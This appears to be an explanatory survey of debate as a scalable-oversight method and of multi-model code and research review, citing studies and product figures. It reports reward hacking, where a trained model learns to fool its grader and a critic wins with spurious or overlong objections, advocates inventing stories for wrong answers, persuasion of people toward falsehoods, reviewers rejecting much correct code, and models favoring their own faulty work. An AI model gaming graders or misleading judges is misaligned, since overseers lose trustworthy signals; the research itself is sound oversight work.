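In a judged debate, two advocates defend opposite answers and attack each other's, often for three rounds, before a judge who usually knows less than they do. The rules forbid the advocates from giving in to each other, so in the lease example, a majority could not persuade the advocate for "no" to stop citing the annex.

This kind of debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, rather than to raise exam scores. Researchers call the supervision problem *scalable oversight*. Someone who can't check an expert's answer may still be able to tell which of two experts is winning an argument.

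### Why a lie should be harder to defend

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models to play debate as a game in which one side's win is the other's loss. Their central claim is that, in such a game, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Nobody has to list every fact about the two places, because each reply targets the weakest point in the other side's case.

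Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some large number. For a small example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to say how many there are in each half of the range. She says four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are really two.
2. Bob picks the false half. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11, which is true, and two from 12 to 15, where there is only one.
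3. Bob picks 12 to 15. Alice says that there is one prime in 12 and 13, which is true, and one in 14 and 15, where there are none.
4. Bob picks 14 and 15. Alice has to name a number, say 15, and the judge divides it by 3.

The judge has only had to add small numbers and test one of them. Each round halves the range, so about 30 rounds would be enough to expose a lie about the primes below a billion. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

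In general, a debate with one statement from each side can settle questions of the form

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means that Alice can make some statement x such that, whatever reply y Bob gives, the judge H accepts her answer to the question q. Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how hard they are. A fast judge who checks a single model's solution can supervise the class NP. With perfect advocates and enough rounds, the same judge can supervise PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger.

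The argument rests on several assumptions. Both advocates must be good enough to find the best reply, and training must bring them to that level and keep them there. They must be unable to forge evidence, since a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody shows the coin. The dispute must also come down to something the judge can check correctly, which a dishonest advocate might prevent by making an argument too tangled for the judge to evaluate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, left open whether such "obfuscated arguments" are an obstacle in practice, a question for tests on harder questions.

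Irving and colleagues tested only a toy version. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. When two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could not forge pixels, so this test met the third assumption by design.

### Judges who could not read the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested judged debate with language models on questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. The advocates, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, could read and quote the story, and a program marked a quote as verified if its words appeared in the text. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate.

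For comparison, some judges talked to a single adviser who defended one of the answers, a setup that researchers call *consultancy*. The adviser defended the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge, without the story | Unaided | One adviser | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Adding a second advocate clearly helped, but the single adviser is a weak baseline. It argues for a side chosen at random, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%, and people who wanted a correct answer would not use such an adviser. The other useful comparison is with a model that could read the story, which scored 92.5%. As with cooperating agents who each hold part of the evidence, giving a model the documents worked better than relying on others to report them.

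Much of the gain came from the quotes. Model judges were more accurate when they saw only verified quotes than when they saw the arguments as well. They did worse with arguments alone, because an advocate for the wrong answer could make up a story that fitted it. Letting human judges question the advocates made no difference. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common cause, in 67% of cases, was that the advocate for the right answer had picked poor quotes.

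### Judges who had the same information

Debate's advantage disappeared when the judge could see everything the advocates saw. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks, and on nine of them it did worse than when it answered without a debate. A weaker judge, Claude 2, gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 advocates on exam questions from MMLU.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this more systematically on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both advocates, and four models each served as judge. In three tasks, the judge could not see the article that held the answer. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, it had the same information as the advocates. For the text questions, the table compares debate with having the judge answer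 unaided.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as the advocates) | Better | Worse |

Debate beat the single adviser on every type of task, but that adviser again argued for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with judging unaided from the same information, debate improved only GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge, and only slightly. On tasks that came with an article, every judge did best when it could read the article.

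Kenton and colleagues then read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. In a set of logic puzzles, 11 of the 12 mistakes were errors of logic by the judge. The losing advocate had often exposed the lie by correctly pointing out the flaw, as the theory requires, but the judge failed to see it. This suggests that the judge's ability limits how well debate works, at least when the judge can see the evidence.

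Debate compared more favorably when Kenton and colleagues looked at cases where the adviser had defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. On text questions with no hidden article, that answer was right 84% of the time. The judge believed the adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected more right answers but also caught many more wrong ones.

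Overall accuracy can hide an improvement in how often a judge rejects wrong answers. Suppose an adviser answers 84 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. The judge accepts 75.6 correct answers and rejects 1.6 incorrect ones, so 77.2 of its verdicts are right. If an opponent makes the judge accept only 80% of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones, the judge rejects 8 incorrect answers instead of 1.6, but its total of right verdicts falls slightly to 75.2. That tradeoff could be worthwhile if a developer uses the judge's verdicts to decide which behavior to reward.

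### People judging claims they may already believe

In practice, judges often have an opinion before the debate starts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical views. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after talking to either two GPT-4o advocates or a single GPT-4o adviser. All the models had sources to cite. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the two advocates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser, which again argued for a randomly chosen side.

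The harm came mostly from wrong advisers. When an adviser contradicted people who had been right, only 49% of them kept the right answer. Among people with mainstream views, a right answer turned wrong in 22.9% of sessions with an adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. Among skeptics, debate beat the adviser by only 4.7 points, which could be chance, so the study supports debate less strongly for the group that most needed persuading.

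Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with a much stronger advocate, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known technologies. About half of the people held a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

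The gain of 16 points is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random second answers would have raised its score. With about 100 people in each condition, the final score has a standard error of about five points and is not clearly above guessing. Results from other groups in the study also suggest a benefit, though. People who read a debate before a group discussion went from 52.0% to 63.0%, and the discussion then added nothing. A vote among separate judges worked better, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%.

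Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to models, without planting any false belief in them first.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The only statistically significant changes were the people's gain, GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall. The middle column matters more for choosing between a debate and a single model. Every model listed was more accurate before the debate than the people were after it. Someone who wanted to know whether a claim was true could have asked Gemini 3 Flash and been right 93% of the time, at a fraction of the cost of six speeches by a larger model. Judged debate is useful when the person has a reason not to trust what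 one model says. Neither study tested the intermediate option of having a single model set out the best case for both sides.

### A critic who is free to agree

Assigning sides forces one advocate to defend an answer it may know is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did not assign sides. One agent solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic running on the same model decided whether to agree. A weaker judge then saw the whole problem and ruled on the solution. In the comparison condition, the first agent defended its own solution with no critic present, so it never had to argue for an answer it rejected.

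They scored the judge with macro-F1, an average of how well it identified right and wrong solutions. The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs, which were smaller open models. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

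Elasky and colleagues explain the split by proposing that a pair gains only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule, especially since the pairs that gained were also the most capable. But the explanation fits the results of Kenton and colleagues, whose weakest judge did not benefit from debate and whose strongest judge had advocates no better than itself.

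They also removed the later rounds, in which the agents replied to each other, and the judges did just as well. Khan and colleagues had likewise found that extra rounds did not help model judges. So in these tests the useful part was a single independent criticism, and the replies made the debates longer without improving accuracy.

### Training one model to argue both sides

All of these experiments used models as their developers had released them, but the theory is about models that have learned to debate well. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained advocates on the same kind of story questions Khan and colleagues used. The strongest recent test is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google DeepMind team measured whether debate training makes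 the model's own answers more accurate.

Developers often train a model by having another model grade its answers. The trouble is that the trained model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, so its grades go up while its answers get worse. This is called *reward hacking*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the grader. In the debate version, a single model played two parts:

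1. As Alice, it wrote a solution.
2. As Bob, it read the solution and criticised it, in no more than 150 words.
3. The grader read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right.
4. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25, and training adjusted the one model on both results.

Without Bob, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned to fool the grader. With Bob, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap. The lasting accuracy is more valuable than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. However, the debate version was deliberately trained with a lower learning rate, which may have delayed some of the hacking.

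The word limit was essential. In early trials without one, Bob's criticisms kept getting longer until he won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right, because the grader favored long texts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect debate training to end this way unless someone restricts the players. They also report that accuracy rose in a similar 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

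When the grader was even weaker, letting Alice reply to Bob made up for the grader's weakness. So rebuttals may matter more in training than they did in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, because they let Alice punish Bob for a false criticism.

### When the wrong advocate is more persuasive

Bob's long criticisms illustrate the most serious objection to judged debate, which is that a judge rewards whatever persuades, and a falsehood may persuade better than the truth. The evidence on this differs greatly depending on whether an opponent is arguing back.

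Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate when they heard two advocates, because it helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate when they heard a single adviser. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that every model argued better for right answers than for wrong ones, but this advantage did not clearly grow with the models' skill.

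Both results may overstate how much debate favours the truth. Developers train these models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues noticed that advocates for wrong answers often conceded. A model without that training, or one that has practised lying, might defend a wrong answer much more convincingly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports another effect, stated in its title, which favours the truth only when the model's belief is correct.

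People are not well protected against a single persuasive model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found in four experiments that AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and raised more than three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of an answer, models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. People who were already confident in the truth resisted better, but 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

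The COVID-19 study suggests that an equally persuasive opponent would often succeed in correcting the liar, and none of this evidence shows otherwise. But Hackenburg and colleagues traced the models' advantage to how much information they could produce quickly, and trained humans were as persuasive as the AI when it had to write at human speed and length. Together with Bob's verbose criticisms, this is a good reason to limit the length of speeches, though a limit also gives an honest advocate less room to make a complicated point.

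### Does it matter whether the advocates are different models?

In most of these experiments, the advocates were copies of one model that disagreed only because a program prompted them to. This is an easy way to guarantee that one of them states the minority view, and unlike persona prompts, it does not depend on the copies reaching different answers by themselves.

Copies also have the advantage of being equally skilled. Khan and colleagues rated advocates the way chess players are rated, so an advocate rated 200 points above its opponent wins about 76% of the time. Their best GPT-4-Turbo advocate was rated roughly 200 points above a GPT-3.5 one. Suppose that defending the right answer is also worth 200 points. The right answer then wins 76% of the time when two copies debate. If one advocate is 200 points stronger than the other, the right answer wins 91% of the time when the stronger advocate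 defends it and 50% when the weaker one does, which averages to about 70%. Unequal advocates therefore make the judge less accurate.

Assigning a model a side to argue, like giving it a persona, doesn't give it knowledge it lacks, so the judge may hear two fluent arguments that both overlook what matters. When two copies of a model share a false belief, the copy assigned to argue for the truth is likely to be less convincing. Using a different model for one side would help if it were about as persuasive and had different gaps in its knowledge.

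More direct evidence supports using different models as judges. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven model judges who read a debate and then discussed it. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from five models, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas and more accurate members to begin with, so the mixture of models may not account for all of the difference.

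## A second model reviewing code

Software companies already sell code review by several AI models at once, so there is some evidence on whether a second model is worth paying for. Developers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, a proposal that somebody reviews before it is added to the main version of a program. An AI agent has often written the change too. On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to The Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*.

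The model that wrote the code can review it in a fresh session, without the conversation that led to it, or a model from another developer can review it. Both options are easy to arrange, and there is a plausible argument for each.

### How GitHub combines its reviewers

GitHub's assistant, Copilot, had already done 60 million code reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. In June 2026, GitHub added a tier that sent complex pull requests to a model with stronger reasoning (GitHub, 2026). By December, it was giving each change to several reviewers, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*.

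The reviewers work without seeing one another's findings. Copilot groups reports of the same problem, filters them and posts what is left as a single review. Its three tiers differ in the number of reviewers and in the filter.

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 3 | 8, across three models |
| Filter | Vote | Additional AI reviewer | Additional AI reviewer |
| Issues caught (GitHub's estimate) | 57% | 61% | 67% |
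| Comments left per review | Just over 1 | Just over 1 | About 2 |
| Median time | About 4 minutes | About 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

In the Lite tier, Copilot publishes a comment only if enough reviewers report the problem. This can reduce false alarms, but it can also cause Copilot to miss more bugs. Suppose, for example, that each of four reviewers has an independent 40% chance of spotting a certain bug and a 10% chance of raising a certain false alarm. If Copilot published every report, it would catch the bug 87% of the time and publish the false alarm 34% of the time. Requiring two reports would reduce these figures to 52% and 5%.

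The vote removes most false alarms, but it also removes many real bugs. If each reviewer had only a 10% chance of spotting a subtle bug, Copilot would report it 5% of the time, as rarely as the false alarm. If the reviewers' errors are correlated, all four may raise the same false alarm, which will then survive any vote.

An additional reviewer can keep a good report that only one reviewer made, or drop a bad one that several made. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. The additional reviewer can open files outside the proposed change, and one showed that the app already handled missing products, so Copilot had a reason to drop the warning. Counting votes would not have helped if all the reviewers had overlooked that file.

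### What GitHub measured

GitHub compared one model with two at the same price, which few of the debate studies did. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best setup with only one model caught 61.3%. The gain of 4.9 points comes from merging separate findings, since the reviewers did not discuss anything. Chen and colleagues got a gain of about the same size on mathematics questions by adding a second model without any exchange.

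The test used GitHub's own benchmark, ReviewBench. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), it contains 219 pull requests from 187 public projects in 19 programming languages. To make the answer key, GitHub collected possible problems from human reviewers, later corrections to the code, analysis tools and AI models. It then merged duplicates and assessed each problem against a shared rubric.

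Suppose the key lists ten problems in a change and a reviewer reports eight, of which five match the key. The reviewer's *recall*, the share of known problems it found, is 5 out of 10. Its *precision*, the share of its reports that match a known problem, is 5 out of 8. Since the key may be incomplete, an AI judge also looks at the other three reports. If it accepts two as real, the benchmark's "augmented" precision is 7 out of 8. GitHub mainly uses recall to compare systems.

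The *ReviewBench* announcement (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes the benchmark's pull requests as representative of GitHub. They are representative in language and project size, but GitHub deliberately included fewer tiny changes and more large ones, where review matters most.

GitHub built ReviewBench, ran the test and sells the product. It also used the benchmark to develop its tiers, so the setups may be tuned to it. The answer key may also favor some models, because a bug that only one family of models tends to notice is more likely to be in the key if that family supplied candidates. Pogorelec does not report how many of the bugs were critical. If there were 200, the two models' lead would be about ten bugs.

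The other results come from real use. GitHub tried Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, and Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft. Going by the medians, Balanced costs about a dollar more per review than Lite and catches four more issues in every hundred. Max costs $6.72 more than Balanced and catches another six. These comparisons are rough because Max reviewed different code. Max also has more reviewers than Balanced, so we can't tell from its higher score how much the mix of models contributes. Balanced had the highest share of comments that pointed to real issues, 75%, so a developer could still expect one comment in four to be wrong or irrelevant.

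An earlier experiment with the Lite tier combined several independent runs into one review. In relative terms, recall rose by 13.6% compared with a single reviewer, the share of comments that led to code changes rose by 8%, and the cost fell by 8%. Several runs can cost less than one only if each is much cheaper, so GitHub must have changed more than the number of runs. The recall and code-change measures are indirect, because GitHub estimated recall from how much human review was still needed and an AI model judged which comments had led to changes.

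### Criticism while the code is being written

Copilot's reviewers never communicate with the code's author, but in another GitHub feature, Rubber Duck, a reviewer does. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) describes the first version. When a developer chose a Claude model to write the code, a reviewer running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 criticised the work at three points: after the plan, after a complicated piece of programming, and after the Claude model had written its tests but before it ran them. The Claude model then revised its work. By June the feature was generally available and used models from several families, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026).

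Reviewing an agent's plan before it writes any code makes sense because each step builds on the one before, and a bad plan is still easy to fix at that stage. Tests are also worth reviewing before they are run, since a test based on the same misunderstanding as the program will pass.

The mistakes in GitHub's examples cause trouble later because nothing visibly fails. In one, a loop kept overwriting the same entry, so three of four search categories disappeared without an error message. In another, new code stopped writing a value that three other files still read.

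In GitHub's test on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus alone. On tasks that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, Sonnet with the reviewer scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. The gains are modest, and the reported comparison leaves out the most useful control, Sonnet reviewed by a second session of Sonnet. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was different from Sonnet, because it was better than Sonnet, or because any pause for criticism helps.

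GitHub's later Copilot Fusion has a similar critique mode, in which one model drafts, another reviews and the first revises. GitHub says that on a coding index, Fusion's highest setting came within two points of Claude Code running Opus 5.5, at about half the cost. But Fusion also sends some tasks to a single model and passes others from a cheap model to a stronger one if a quality check fails, so its overall score is weak evidence of how much the critique helps.

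### A fresh session against a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) makes the comparison missing from GitHub's figures. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In dedicated sessions, the same model then planted five errors in each piece, 150 in total. Song tested ten ways of reviewing the work, using each three times per piece, for 900 review sessions.

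The reviewers were the author model and three models from other developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. All the scores are low, partly because reporting a real defect that nobody had planted counts as a false alarm.

| Reviewer | Saw the original request | Saw only the finished work |
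|---|---|---|
| Author model, same conversation | 27.1% | – |
| Author model, second review in the same conversation | 21.7% | – |
| Author model, fresh session | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

Song compared every other condition with the fresh session that saw only the work. The only significant difference was that a second review in the same conversation did worse. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, but one of its reviews was not measurably better than one fresh-session review. A cheap outside model offered no advantage.

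Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. Two fresh-session reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one fresh-session review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%). The difference of 14 points has a 95% interval from 6.7 to 22.0.

Much of this gain could come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one, since GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors in that run, as many as the two fresh sessions combined. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces of work where no session had failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points has an interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so it may be due to chance. The experiment can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a more capable one.

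The two reviewers did miss partly different errors. Of the 85 errors that the mixed pair found, both reviewers found 35, the fresh session alone found 21 and GPT-5.4 alone found 29. But they overlapped more than independent reviewers would. If one reviewer finds 56 of 150 errors and the other 64, independent misses would leave them with about

150 × (1 − (94/150) × (86/150)) ≈ 96

errors between them, rather than 85. Some errors were simply hard for both.

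On the ten pieces of code, the fresh session had an F1 score of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the original request and 29.8% for GPT-5.4 without it. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted errors than the fresh session but raised more false alarms. On the tutorials, all six outside conditions beat all four that used the author model. With only ten pieces of work in each category and no margins of error, these differences are suggestive at most.

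An outside reviewer can also raise false alarms because of gaps in its knowledge. Song used keywords to class 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms this way. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool associated with the author model as nonexistent.

All these numbers warrant caution, partly because Song is the paper's only author and much of it builds on his own earlier preprints. When he audited the records, he found one run of self-review in which 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. He excluded that run and 14 failed sessions, and published the main results with and without these exclusions. The remaining reviews by the author model have no raw output to check them against.

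The scoring may also have favored GPT-5.4. A program matched findings to planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the main comparison were in English. Nobody checked the matches by hand. The headline pair was also one of the higher-scoring pairs, because the main comparison used the fresh-session run that found 56 errors, while the other two found 37 and 29. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and fresh-session pairs found 30% to 43%. The mixed pairs kept their lead, but a typical pair would find fewer errors than the headline pair did.

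The design is also a weak test of whether models overlook their own mistakes, because Claude planted these errors on purpose. A model's blind spots should matter most for errors it made without noticing.

### Reviewers that can't tell right from wrong

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, used mistakes of that kind. The two Amazon researchers gave coding agents chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of real Python projects. Each request built on the code as the agent had left it, and the agent never learned whether its work had passed the hidden tests. On average, the ten agents completed 51% of the chains. When an agent missed a mistake, it declared the request finished and built the next one on the faulty code.

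To test whether a reviewer would have caught these mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. They removed anything in the code's history that identified the author, then had all ten models review all 2,180 implementations. The reviewers worked in fresh sessions, could write and run tests, and had up to 60 model calls for each implementation.

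| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |

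The Claude models, Kimi K3 and two GLM models accepted nearly everything. The GPT models rejected a great deal, including about half of the correct code. Neither habit amounts to telling right from wrong, and *Youden's J* measures exactly that ability:

J = share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted − 1.

A perfect reviewer scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A reviewer that accepts everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that rejects everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. GPT-6 Astra scores 0.596 + 0.416 − 1, or about 0.01.

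Suppose that 20 of 100 finished changes are wrong. At the rates in the table, Opus 5 would accept about 18 of the wrong changes and 78 of the correct ones, so 18.6% of the accepted changes would be wrong. Astra would accept only 8 wrong changes, but it would also reject 47 of the 80 correct ones, so 19.5% of the 41 or so changes it accepted would be wrong. Both figures are close to the 20% expected without review, and Astra would also create a lot of needless work by rejecting so many correct changes. Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, would lower the figure to 17.3%.

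In 94% to 98% of the reviews, the reviewers wrote tests that ran and exercised the code. But the tests rarely distinguished the correct version from the wrong one. Opus 5.5 did best: the correct version passed its tests and the wrong one failed them in 12.8% of pairs.

A reliable outside signal was far more useful. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta sent the agent a message saying only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Naming the failing tests once helped repairs about as much as repeating the bare message over three rounds.

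They also tested the effect of false alarms by sending the same message after some correct submissions. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain. The GPT models rejected correct code at close to this higher rate, and they also missed 40% to 55% of the wrong code.

This test set a different task from the one behind GitHub's estimate that 75% of the comments in its Balanced tier point to real issues, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A reviewer can find a real problem in a change without being able to say whether the whole change meets its specification. The wrong code in this test had also already got past its author, who had usually run tests on it, so many of the easy mistakes were gone. Hidden tests determined what counted as wrong, and models had written the specifications without a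 human check, so some of the failures may depend on details that a reasonable reviewer would not consider errors. Still, the test closely matches the situation in which an agent says it has finished and someone wants a second model to confirm it.

### Why a model misses its own mistakes

Suppose a request says that customers may return goods within 30 days, and a model takes this to mean working days. It writes the program and the tests on that basis, and all the tests pass. The conversation now contains this interpretation and several pages of code built on it. If someone asks the model to check its work, it has little reason to revisit the interpretation unless something from outside contradicts it.

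Song cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that models became less accurate when they tried to correct themselves within a conversation without outside feedback. He also cites Kamoi and colleagues, who trace the problem to finding errors rather than fixing them. This fits the BOBA results, where agents repaired a good share of their mistakes once somebody told them there was one.

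A fresh session removes the conversation, so the model has to interpret the request again. That should help if the first interpretation was a slip, but not if the model nearly always takes such requests to mean working days. Song's experiment gives only weak support for fresh sessions. The fresh session that saw only the work scored 1.5 points higher than review in the same conversation, which could be chance, and the one that also saw the request scored lower.

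Models also tend to favor text they wrote themselves, as a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues found. In the BOBA code reviews, the three GPT reviewers similarly accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but 37% to 52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'.

This is good evidence that a model is too easy on its own work, even in a fresh session with no author's name on the code. It is weaker evidence that another model is a better judge, because the GPT reviewers were also easier on their own correct code. They rejected 14% to 34% of it, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct code. Having one of them review another model's code would catch more bad code but also reject more good code.

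A model may prefer its own code because it interprets an ambiguous request the same way when reviewing as it did when writing. It will then judge its own code correct and object to another model's code that follows a different interpretation. Familiar style could produce the same pattern, and the acceptance rates don't show which explanation is right.

### Many sessions of one model

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sells a review tool in which several agents look for bugs in the same pull request at the same time, according to Help Net Security's *New Claude tool uses AI agents to find bugs in pull requests* (2026). Larger changes get more agents. A verification step then filters out false alarms, and the tool ranks the remaining bugs by severity. It posts them as comments, and people decide whether to approve the change. The article mentions no other company's models, so all the agents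 are presumably Claude.

The process addresses some of the problems with self-review. An agent that starts without the author's conversation does not inherit the author's reasons for writing the code that way. Several searches find more bugs than a single search, and a separate check can remove the extra false alarms they produce. The process can't remove a blind spot that every session of Claude shares. Such a blind spot could lead the searchers to miss a bug or the verification step to dismiss a correct report.

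Anthropic had used the tool on its own code for months before releasing it. Of the pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 84% received at least one finding, with an average of 7.5. For those under 50 lines, the figures were 31% and 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but they may not bother to mark a comment they disagree with, so the true share of false alarms could be higher. These figures don't show how many bugs the tool missed, or whether one long session with the same budget would have found as many bugs. The reviews are expensive, at an average of $15 to $25 each.

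The best argument for staying with one model comes from GitHub's test, although GitHub uses it to support mixing models. At $3 per review, the best single-model setup caught about 93% as many critical bugs as the two models together. A team that already works with one developer's models can get most of the benefit without sending its code to a second company. Song's results on code also support using one model, but only weakly. For software where one missed bug could be very expensive, the remaining 7% may well justify a second model if it is about as capable as the first and someone checks its reports against the code.

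## Research reports drafted, criticised and compared by different models

Systems that use several models for research rely on another model to review, merge or compare what the others wrote. Developers can't check a research report by running it, as they can with code, and a program can't take a vote between several reports.

Researcher, a tool within Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, searches the web and the user's own files, then writes a long report with citations. AI companies call this process *deep research*. In March 2026, Microsoft added two modes that combine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and described them in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026).

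### One report or two

The first mode, Critique, is a form of cross-model review.

1. One model plans the work, searches for sources and writes a draft.
2. A second model checks the draft against a rubric. It asks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report covers what the user wanted, and whether every key claim has a precise citation.
3. The second model then writes an improved version, which is the report that the user receives.

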